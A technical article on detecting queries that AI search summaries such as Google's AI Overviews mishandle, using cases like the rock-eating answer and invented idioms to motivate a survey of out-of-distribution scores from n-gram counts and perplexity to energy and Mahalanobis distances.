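# Detecting Queries That AI Search Summaries Will Mishandle

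## How a search summary goes wrong on a strange query

A search summary system is a search engine feature that retrieves web pages and has a language model write a single answer from them. The best known is AI Overviews, which Google released in the United States in May 2024. It places a short text, with links to supporting pages, above the ordinary results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the feature's medical answers, puts its audience at 2.5 billion people a month. Searchers cannot turn it off, but they can filter a results page to show only plain links. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

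Some of the most famous mistakes in AI search summaries came from strange queries, such as questions that almost nobody had asked before or newly made-up sayings. A system that recognised these queries in time could withhold the summary or word it more carefully. The aim is to detect mishandled queries, which are those that get a false, unsupported or misleading summary, or are wrongly refused one. Wrong refusals are included because otherwise a system that never answered would look perfect.

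### From query to summary

The process has four steps: triggering, retrieval, writing and display.

Triggering is the decision whether to show a summary. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) gives two conditions: the summary should add something to the ordinary results, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. Google does not publish the criteria or the cutoffs, so outsiders have to infer them from the system's behaviour. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, or 13.7% overall. A strange query phrased as a question therefore starts with fairly high odds of getting a summary.

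Google's guide for website owners describes two retrieval techniques. In retrieval-augmented generation, the ranking systems fetch relevant pages and the model writes from their contents. In query fan-out, the model also searches for related queries it generates. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might add searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The pages that reach the model may therefore match one of these added queries better than the one the user typed.

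Google has not published the details of how AI Overviews are written, but Google Cloud's *Get search summaries (Legacy)* documents a simpler product for businesses. A developer chooses how many top results to summarise, for example three. The system takes short passages from those results, and a model turns them into a paragraph with numbered citations. If the search returns fewer results than requested, the summary uses whatever results there are.

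Some systems may score a summary before displaying it. A Google patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, describes selecting documents, running their content through a language model, and computing a confidence measure for a portion of the resulting summary. Google filed it in March 2023 and received it that September, according to Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site. The patent is evidence that Google has considered this method, but only weak evidence that Google uses it.

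A check for bad queries can sit at three points in this process:

- Before retrieval, the system has only the words of the query. A check here is quick and cheap, and it can save the cost of everything that follows.
- After retrieval, the system also has the pages, so a check can take in how many there are, how well they match the query and whether they look serious.
- After drafting, a check can compare the draft with the pages and use signals from inside the model. It has the most to go on, but the system has already paid for the draft.

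There is some evidence that Google also decides whether to show an overview after generating it, although the word "triggering" suggests a decision at the very start. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. The code of the results pages contained 157 overviews that Google had generated and then hidden. About 16% of the hidden overviews had low relevance to the query, against about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also agreed less often with the featured snippet, a passage that Google lifts from a single page (31%, against 67% of visible overviews). These differences suggest a quality check after drafting, but the hidden overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, so a rule about sensitive topics could explain at least some of the hiding.

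### Two failures

In May 2024 people typed "how many rocks should i eat" into Google. The technology blogger Gruber (2024) recorded the AI overview, which attributed to UC Berkeley geologists the advice to eat at least one small rock a day for the minerals and vitamins. It added that some people advise against pebbles because they can get stuck in the large intestine. The answer was real, although fake screenshots of absurd overviews were circulating that week. Platformer's reporter got a version recommending one to three rocks a day (*Google's AI search setback*), and Google later discussed the case.

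The advice came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, had posted an excerpt, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), because the photograph with the article showed a geophysicist who advises the company. The excerpt matches the query well. It names Berkeley geologists, gives a daily amount, and recommends hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream.

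Google explained in a blog post that practically no one had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any serious page discussed it. Such a gap in the web's coverage is called a data void. The error began at retrieval, which returned a joke as source material. The writing step added little error because the overview repeated the page's advice, so comparing the draft with its source would not have caught the problem. A useful check would have tested, just after retrieval, whether the few matching pages were meant seriously.

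In the same post, Google said that overviews generally don't make things up the way other language model products might, and that their errors usually have other causes, such as a misread query or a lack of good pages. The rocks answer fits that description, but the failures that drew attention in April 2025 fit it much less well.

Users had noticed that they could type any invented phrase, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation. The most quoted example was the invented saying "You can't lick a badger twice". Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reported that the overview took it to mean that you can't deceive someone a second time after they have been tricked once. *Hallucinated proverbs*, by the linguist Zwicky, quotes a WIRED article in which an overview gave "never throw a poodle at a pig" a biblical origin.

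The software developer Willison (2025) searched for "A swan won't prevent a hurricane meaning" and got a detailed reading of the swan as a symbol of something small and harmless. It came with two links, one about Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan" event and the other about how to cope with black swans in general. Retrieval had evidently found pages that shared words with the phrase but had nothing to do with it as a saying. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) also tested invented phrases, and noted that the results page showed the overview together with a notice that the exact string had no results.

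In these cases the writing step failed. Retrieval correctly found nothing relevant, but the model made up a meaning from the words in the phrase and presented it as the meaning of an established saying. The triggering step then let the text through even though the search engine had already registered that nothing matched. Comparing the draft with the linked pages would not have prevented the rocks answer, but it should work fairly well here, because a page about Hurricane Milton does not support a claim about a proverb.

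Ordinary fact-checking is less promising. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, covers the same kind of error, in which a model treats a fabricated expression as real. It classes these errors as ones external fact-checking cannot reliably catch, because judging them takes knowledge of the language and culture. There is seldom a page stating that a given saying does not exist, and when one does appear, it can lead to a new error. Zwicky searched for "a loose dog won't surf" after WIRED had used it as an example of an invented phrase. The overview cited the WIRED article and described the phrase as a playful idiom invented by Google AI Overviews.

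### What can be said for the answers

The badger answer is partly defensible, which matters for what a detector should do. Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) points out that new expressions appear all the time and that people mishear or misremember old ones. Someone who types an unknown phrase followed by "meaning" has often just heard another person use it. In that case they want a plausible reading, and the badger answer gives a sensible one.

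A phrase can also be real even if it is absent from the record. Zwicky describes a comic strip in which a teenager invents an idiom, "had the radish", to see whether it will catch on. The proverb scholar Wolfgang Mieder recognised it as a real expression that some Vermonters use for something spent or done for. A system that refused to discuss any phrase it could not find would not help people who heard this one and looked it up.

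The defence justifies guessing at a meaning, but not claiming that the phrase is an established saying, let alone one from the Bible. The summary could have reported no record of the saying and then offered a possible meaning, labelled as a guess. That would have kept the useful interpretation without the false claim. For some queries, this kind of answer is better than either a normal summary or no summary.

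Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that the absurd answers are in a sense correct, because people who ask how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something ridiculous to share and discuss, not a sober reply. This is probably right about most people who typed the rocks query once it was famous, and it is a reason not to estimate everyday harm from viral examples. But it is little help in designing a detector, because the system cannot tell from the text alone who is joking, and Sarkar accepts that a less obvious absurdity can mislead someone who asks in earnest.

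### Five kinds of query

"Strange" covers at least five kinds of query, and the right response differs for each.

Random characters, such as "zxqv plrrt kkjw", have no meaning, but Google now answers some of these queries with an overview. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) shows one suggesting that the input may have been a typo or random keyboard input, which is a good response.

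Fluent nonsense is a grammatical string of real words that make no sense together, such as "what temperature does a promise fold at". It is harder to spot because every word is common and spelled correctly, and many pages mention temperatures or folding.

A false-premise query is a meaningful question that assumes something untrue, such as "when did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry". Einstein's prize was in physics. Many reliable pages cover it, and a good summary uses them to correct the premise.

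A sensible question can run into a data void. For example, the question of who carved the font in a small village church has a true answer, but the web may not contain it. In that case, the summary should say that the search found nothing reliable.

Some queries are new but ordinary. Nobody may ever have typed "can i use oat milk for buttermilk in rye soda bread for forty people", but a system can answer it from common pages about substitutions and quantities, so refusing would be a mistake.

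Real queries often belong to more than one kind. The badger query combines a fluent but meaningless phrase with the false premise that it is a saying, and it falls in a data void. The rocks question rests on the premise that eating some number of rocks is advisable, and it also had almost no serious coverage.

### Unusual and mishandled

A search company needs to know whether its system will mishandle a query. Most detection methods that work from the query's text instead assess whether the query is unusual, although the two are easy to confuse.

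Researchers call an input out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it is unlike the data used to build a system or a detector. Whether a query counts as OOD depends on the data it is compared with, called the reference distribution. The words of the badger query are ordinary for English text, but the phrase was unknown among the sayings recorded on the web. The rocks question was nearly absent from Google's query logs until May 2024, when the screenshots spread and people rushed to try it. It then became a familiar query but was no easier to answer.

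The oat milk question shows that an unusual query can be harmless, but familiar queries can also produce bad summaries. In May 2026, Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported that people who typed "disregard", "ignore" or "remember" to look up a definition got an overview that treated the word as an instruction. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) described the same fault and noted that the search engine Kagi still showed the definition as usual. Google acknowledged the misreading and promised a fix. One-word dictionary lookups are so familiar that no measure of strangeness would have flagged these queries.

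Milder faults are common on popular queries too, and even a perfect detector of unusual queries would miss them. Xu and colleagues split overviews for trending searches into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% had no support in the cited pages. The cited page contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other 7.0%. The 11% is not an error rate, because an unsupported claim may still be true and the crawler may have missed some supporting text. Hu and colleagues used everyday questions from parents to compare 322 pairs of overviews and featured snippets that appeared on the same page, and found that about a third of the pairs were inconsistent.

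### Scoring ten queries

A detector usually gives each query a score, with higher scores for more suspicious queries. One common way to compute the score uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. If we treat each list as a point in space, "how to boil an egg" and "egg boiling time" are close together, while "weather tomorrow" is far from both. A simple score is the distance from a query's point to the nearest point from a log of past queries.

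Suppose a developer scores ten queries this way, from 0 (familiar) to 1 (unlike anything in the log). The system then responds to all ten, and people judge the results. The scores and judgements here are invented.

| Query | Score | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| zxqv plrrt kkjw | 0.95 | good (notes a likely typo) |
| you can't lick a badger twice meaning | 0.85 | mishandled |
| what temperature does a promise fold at | 0.80 | mishandled |
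| can i use oat milk for buttermilk in rye soda bread for forty people | 0.70 | good |
| how many rocks should i eat | 0.60 | mishandled |
| when did einstein win the nobel prize in chemistry | 0.40 | good (corrects the premise) |
| how to boil an egg | 0.20 | good |
| capital of australia | 0.15 | good |
| disregard | 0.10 | mishandled |
| weather tomorrow | 0.05 | good |

The developer sets a threshold, and the detector flags every query that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of bad queries that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good queries that it wrongly flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the top five queries in the table. These include three of the four mishandled queries, a detection rate of 75%, and two of the six good ones, a false-alarm rate of 33%. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.75, the detector no longer flags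 the oat milk question, but it also misses the query about rocks, and the rates fall to 50% and 17%. The detector flags "disregard" only if the threshold is below 0.10. The detection rate is then 100%, but the detector also flags five of the six good queries.

Because the two rates move together, researchers often summarise a detector with a measure that does not depend on any one threshold, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad query scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

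Pairing each of the table's four bad queries with each of its six good ones gives 24 pairs. The badger and promise queries each outscore five good queries, the rocks query outscores four, and "disregard" outscores one. The bad query therefore scores higher in 15 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.63, which is not much better than guessing.

If the developer had asked people to mark the unusual queries instead of the mishandled ones, they would presumably have picked the top five in the table. Each of those scores higher than each of the bottom five, so the same ten scores would then have an AUROC of 1.

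## Detecting unfamiliar wording from query logs and text probability

The simplest test for a strange query is to flag it if it has never appeared in the log of past searches, but this flags too many good queries. Google's John Mueller said that about 15% of queries are new every day, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. He had expected AI tools to raise the share, but it comes out at around 15% each time Google recalculates it. The share has stayed there for more than a decade, according to Think with Google's *How well do you know Google Search?*, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) gives a figure of 25% for 2007.

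Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. That is roughly 14 billion a day, so about 2 billion searches a day are new. Most are presumably harmless, like the question about oat milk in rye soda bread.

A rule that withholds summaries for all new queries can block far more good summaries than bad ones. As an invented example, suppose that 150 of every 1,000 searches are new, and that 10 of the 1,000 would get a bad summary, half of them for new queries. The rule would catch 5 of the 10 bad summaries, a detection rate of 50%, with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. It would withhold 29 good summaries for every bad one.

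The log lookup also treats all new queries alike. "How to boil an eggg" and "zxqv plrrt kkjw" might both be new, although the first is one letter away from a query that people type often. A finer test breaks the query into pieces and measures how common the pieces are.

### Counting letters and words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive letters or words. The simplest gibberish detectors use pairs of letters. A developer takes a large sample of English, counts how often each pair occurs, and uses the counts to calculate how likely each letter is to follow another. For example, "u" is very likely to follow "q", while "v" is very unlikely to. To score a query, the program looks up the probability for each successive pair and averages the logarithms. "Zxqv" gets a low score because "zx", "xq" and "qv" are all rare, while "hurricane" consists of common pairs.

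A detector like this is small and fast, and it should catch most random typing. It also flags real strings that don't look like English, such as part numbers, Polish surnames and Qsymia, a weight-loss drug. Checking the search index helps, because a string that appears on thousands of serious pages is unlikely to be noise. The detector misses pronounceable invented words such as "blontering". The log lookup misses "asdfghjkl", because so many people have typed it that it counts as a familiar query.

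Counting also works for phrases. "Boil an egg" appears on many pages, while "promise fold at" appears on few or none. But people combine words so freely that most five- or six-word sequences in perfectly good queries are missing from any collection of text, and a plain count gives them all a probability of zero. Two standard methods avoid these zeros. Backoff uses a shorter sequence when the longer one has no count, and smoothing adds a small amount to every count. Neither method can distinguish a new phrase that makes sense from a new one that doesn't.

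### Perplexity

A language model estimates the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. Unlike a table of counts, it can give a reasonable probability to a sequence that never occurred in its training text, because it has learned which words appear in similar contexts. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one score. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

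perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

Multiplying the probabilities of a text's n tokens together, taking the nth root and inverting the result gives the text's perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

If a model gives the five words in "how to boil an egg" probabilities of 0.05, 0.4, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, their product is 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000, and the fifth root of 50,000 is about 8.7. The table adds three more queries, one of them a made-up saying. All the probabilities are invented.

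| Query | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| how to boil an egg | 0.05, 0.4, 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 | 8.7 |
| never trust a baker with clean shoes | 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 0.002, 0.2, 0.01, 0.05 | 28 |
| qsymia dosage | 0.002, 0.001, 0.2, 0.05 | 84 |
| zxqv plrrt | 0.001, 0.002, 0.01, 0.001, 0.005, 0.05 | 242 |

With a threshold of 50, the detector flags the noise and the drug query but not the fake saying. A search engine should flag the saying rather than the drug query, since reliable pages give the dosage of Qsymia and no page explains the saying. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches the saying, but the detector still flags the drug query and would also flag many ordinary queries. The saying gets a low score because it follows a familiar pattern ("never trust a … with …") and uses everyday words. The badger saying also has a familiar pattern and everyday words.

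Perplexity is also misleading for short queries. For a single token, it is 1/p, where p is the token's probability. If a model gives "disregard" a probability of 1 in 50,000 as an opening word, the word's perplexity is 50,000, about 200 times that of the random characters. Almost any one-word dictionary lookup would therefore seem highly unusual. A model trained on search queries instead of ordinary prose would do better, since it would have seen many one-word texts.

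There is good evidence that perplexity tracks how well a model's training data covers a text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public, the perplexity of a statement correlated strongly with n-gram counts in that data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses perplexity under a reference model as one measure of how far one body of prompts differs from another. That is probably easier than judging single queries, because averaging over many prompts reduces the noise from each short one. However, familiar wording is a poor predictor of correct answers. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that query perplexity predicted which questions a model could answer with an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.58.

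### Does nonsense look improbable?

Perplexity might still be useful if senseless text reliably had a low probability. Two experiments from 2025 point in different directions.

*Shades of Zero* (2025) used 70 opening phrases, each with several endings. "Baking a cake inside" could continue with "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) or "a sigh" (nonsense). The 149 people who sorted the phrases labelled the nonsense ones as nonsense 83% of the time. The study then measured the surprisal of each ending, which is the negative logarithm of its probability given the opening. Probabilities from five neural models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, clearly separated the categories. Those from a model based on n-gram counts from 2.6 trillion tokens, with backoff and smoothing, did not, so neural models pick up something about sense that the counts do not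 contain.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for 35 language models tested on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" is unlikely but possible. Replacing "guest" with "medication" makes it impossible. On pairs like this one, where the impossible word fits the topic and the possible word does not, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Size didn't help. In one family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy never rose above chance at any point in training.

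Word choice probably explains most of the disagreement, because the probabilities seem to follow associations between words. Medication is closely associated with cures, while a sigh has nothing to do with baking. If the probabilities do follow such associations, "what temperature does a promise fold at" might stand out, but "what temperature does a cake bake an oven at" might not.

Neither experiment closely matches a search engine's task. Both compared sentences with the same opening, but a detector has to compare queries that differ in topic and length, which also affect the score. Michaelov and colleagues also tested only base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Their result concerns the probabilities these models assign to sentences, and an assistant might well identify the same sentence as absurd if asked about it directly.

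### Why a probable text can still be unfamiliar

Work on images revealed a more basic problem than individual bad queries slipping through. A generative model, which assigns a probability to any picture, can give higher probabilities to pictures unlike its training data than to pictures like it. Researchers had assumed that unfamiliar pictures would get low probabilities. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles.

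The scores are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. One model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, gave 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.39 for house numbers. The same thing happened with two other types of model, and when the training set was clothing and the unfamiliar set was handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more probable. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, note that the effect is most likely when the unfamiliar data is in some sense simpler than the training data.

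For example, suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads in a row, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. Nearly all real sequences contain some tails, typically about ten. A detector that equates high probability with normality would rate the all-heads sequence as the most normal, although anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin.

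*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that checks whether an input's probability is close to the usual values for familiar data, so it can flag probabilities that are too high as well as too low. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

Repetition in text has an effect like that of the all-heads sequence. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) used test sentences with "and true is true" added five times. When perplexity was used to detect these sentences, the AUROC was 0.196, so the padded sentences usually looked more familiar than normal ones. A typicality test might catch such padding, but it would not obviously help with the saying about the baker, whose perplexity of 28 is neither very high nor very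 low.

Length can similarly mislead a detector that uses a text's total probability. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long texts look improbable whatever they contain. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treated long newsgroup posts as familiar and short snippets of film reviews as unfamiliar. Total probability under Llama 2 gave an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that it almost always ranked the snippets as more familiar than the posts. Perplexity avoids most of this problem because it averages over tokens.

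### Likelihood ratios

Another remedy is to compare two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from the idea that every input mixes meaningful content with background, such as the plain areas of a picture or the very common words in a sentence. Background can dominate the probability without indicating whether the content is familiar. They score an input x by

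log ratio = log p(x under the familiar model) − log p(x under the background model)

The familiar model is trained on the normal data. The background model has the same design but is trained on a copy in which roughly 10% to 20% of the characters or pixels have been replaced at random. This destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves the general composition, or background, mostly intact. Both models therefore give the background a similar probability, which cancels out in the ratio of the familiar model's probability to the background model's. A low ratio indicates an unfamiliar input.

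Ren and colleagues developed the method for DNA, to recognise bacteria from groups absent from a classifier's training data. Raw probability depended heavily on how many of the DNA letters were G or C, and it gave an AUROC of 0.626. The ratio raised this to 0.755, which is still weak. On the pairing of clothing and digits, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994.

Large language models make it unnecessary to damage any data. Zhang and colleagues compared a general model with a copy that had received extra training on the familiar material. A pharmacy website, for example, could train such a copy on its own search log. The general model gives "qsymia dosage" a total probability of 2 in 100 million (the product of the four numbers in the table). The pharmacy model might make that query 1,000 times more probable and the baker saying 100 times less probable. The ratio of the two models'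 probabilities would then correctly rank the drug query as more familiar than the saying, whereas perplexity ranked them the other way round. Random characters would be about equally improbable under both models, so the ratio is of little use for detecting them.

The test results support this explanation fairly well. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.993 on one set of short requests to a voice assistant, against 0.912 for raw probability. On a harder set with 150 familiar types of request, the figures were 0.917 and 0.821. On newsgroup posts, where raw probability had ranked familiar and unfamiliar text almost entirely backwards (0.008), the ratio scored 1.000. But raw probability did better on spam text messages (0.960 against 0.866). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the deliberate misspellings in spam, which make it unlike the natural language that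 a general model represents. Keyboard noise should cause the same problem, so a letter-pair detector would still be useful alongside the ratio.

The ratio did worse on questions. With a model specialised in mathematics, its AUROC for separating maths problems from general reading-comprehension questions was 0.21. With a legal model and the same general questions, it was 0.25. Both are well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Scoring the model's answer to each question instead of the question raised the figures to 0.64 and 0.91, probably because a short question contains too little text to go on, while a specialised model tends to write something odd when a question falls outside its subject. But the system then has to generate an answer first, which removes the main advantage of checking the query's wording, that it could be done before anything else.

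In general web search, a model trained on the full query log might differ from a general model mainly in style, because Google's log covers nearly everything people write about, while a pharmacy's covers a narrow subject. A search company could instead train the familiar model only on queries whose summaries reviewers had rated as good. The score would then at least be aimed at mishandled queries instead of unusual ones.

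### Changes of style and changes of meaning

To explain what perplexity is good for, Arora, Huang and He distinguish a background shift, a change in style, genre or setting, from a semantic shift, a change in the content that matters for the task. For a program trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, restaurant reviews are a background shift. For a program that sorts news into five topics, a story that belongs to none of them is a semantic shift.

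They compared two detectors on 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar texts. One used perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model, after extra training on the familiar texts. The other used a classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gave to any category. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs that differed in style, and confidence did better on both pairs that differed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for three of these pairs, and its last row gives the AUROC for a separate test with edited reviews.

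| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Main change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Style | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| News on five topics | News on other topics | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries of four types | Entries of other types | Meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Long film reviews | Film reviews with small edits that reverse the verdict | Meaning | 0.535 | 0.637 |

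Perplexity counts every token, including those irrelevant to the task, so it changes a lot when the vocabulary shifts generally and hardly at all when only a few crucial words change. A classifier's confidence depends mostly on the features that distinguish its categories. The models tested were small by current standards. When Arora, Huang and He tried larger ones, the classifier caught up considerably with perplexity on changes of style, but results on changes of meaning stayed about the same.

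Perplexity separated the business reviews almost perfectly from the film reviews the classifier had learned from, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4% against 93.8%). Withholding output on them would have discarded good answers without improving accuracy. In search, a rule based on perplexity could withhold answers most often from people who write in dialect or in a second language, even when their questions are easy to answer. Some changes of style do reduce accuracy. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on texts from a different source, and perplexity detected that change well too, with an AUROC of 0.946.

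The edited reviews are the closest match to a false-premise query. Changing "physics" to "chemistry" in a question about Einstein's Nobel Prize replaces one common word with another and keeps the same style, so perplexity should barely change. Classifier confidence can't readily replace perplexity, because open web search has no fixed list of categories for a classifier to choose from. Detecting a change of meaning in open web search requires some other way to represent what a query is about.

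## Measuring how far a query lies from what the system covers

Embeddings place similar texts close together even when the wording differs, so a detector can use them to check whether a new query resembles the material that a system covers. The detector can use a classifier that sorts inputs into known categories, and treat a low confidence score as a warning. It can also use a distance score, which measures how far the query's embedding lies from those of known examples. Researchers developed most of these scores for pictures and later applied them to text.

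### Confidence scores

A classifier with K categories computes K numbers for each input x, called logits and written f₁(x) to f_K(x). A higher logit means a better match with that category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging an input when this score is low. Arora, Huang and He used the same score as their measure of classifier confidence.

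A classifier's confidence is misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even higher for real digits.

On text, the results depended on how much the unfamiliar material differed from the familiar. A classifier trained on film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. For newsgroup posts, with 15 familiar subjects and 5 unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was 0.75. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text scored only 0.61 on blogs, where its average confidence was 93%. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the maximum softmax probability as a baseline still not trivial to beat.

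ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to this score. It divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. At T = 1 the score depends mainly on the gap between the highest logit and its closest rivals. At a high temperature, such as 1,000, it depends on the average gap between the highest logit and all the others. ODIN also nudges the input slightly in the direction that raises the score:

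x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log p_max(x; T))

Here p_max is the maximum softmax probability at temperature T, and ε is the size of the nudge. The nudge tends to raise the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, widening the gap between them. In one test on pictures, Liang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The plain softmax detector then wrongly accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar pictures, while ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3%.

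Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on 1,000 pictures from each unfamiliar set, then tested on the rest of that set. They report that the choice of tuning pictures seems to matter little, but a search company would still need some examples of the queries it wants to catch. The method is also harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The program has to make a small change to the embedding instead.

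Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, addressed another weakness of the softmax, which is that it discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 9, 1 and 1 give a maximum probability of 0.999, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −3, because the gaps are the same. The energy score keeps the size:

E(x) = −log[exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

This formula uses a temperature of 1. The two sets of logits have energies of about −9 and −5, and the higher energy, −5, counts as more suspicious. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the top logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal.

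In one example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of animals and vehicles gave a familiar picture a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The average improvement was smaller than in this example. Across six sets of unfamiliar pictures, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones, using energy instead of confidence reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets. Extra training on a large collection of unrelated pictures cut the share wrongly accepted to about 3%, but this training again requires examples of unfamiliar material.

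### Distance scores

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, worked with the embeddings inside a classifier instead of its final probabilities. They computed the average embedding μ_c of the training examples in each category c, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all categories, which records how widely examples spread around their averages in each direction. For an input with embedding z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category is:

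D(z) = the smallest value, over all categories c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the known examples vary little. For example, if weather queries name many different places but have nearly the same grammar, unusual grammar adds much more to the distance than an unusual place name does.

When the familiar pictures showed animals and vehicles and the unfamiliar ones showed house numbers, this distance alone had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.967 for ODIN. Lee and colleagues reached 0.991 by also changing the input slightly, as ODIN does, and combining distances from several layers of the network. Much of the method's advantage over ODIN therefore came from these additions.

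The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each category forms a single cloud around its average, roughly the shape of an egg. A nearest-neighbour score makes no such assumption. It keeps the embeddings of all known examples and measures the distance from the query to the k-th closest:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest known example. Using, say, the tenth closest instead of the closest keeps one odd log entry from making a strange query look familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every embedding to length 1 before measuring, so only its direction matters. It notes that approximate search can find the neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of stored items, which makes the method practical for a search engine.

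### When the two kinds of score disagree

Suppose a small search tool covers only weather and cooking, and each query's embedding has two numbers. The log contains four weather queries at (1, 0), (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (3, 0), and four cooking queries at (−1, 0), (−2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5) and (−3, 0). A classifier has learned logits of 2a for weather and −2a for cooking, where a is the first coordinate.

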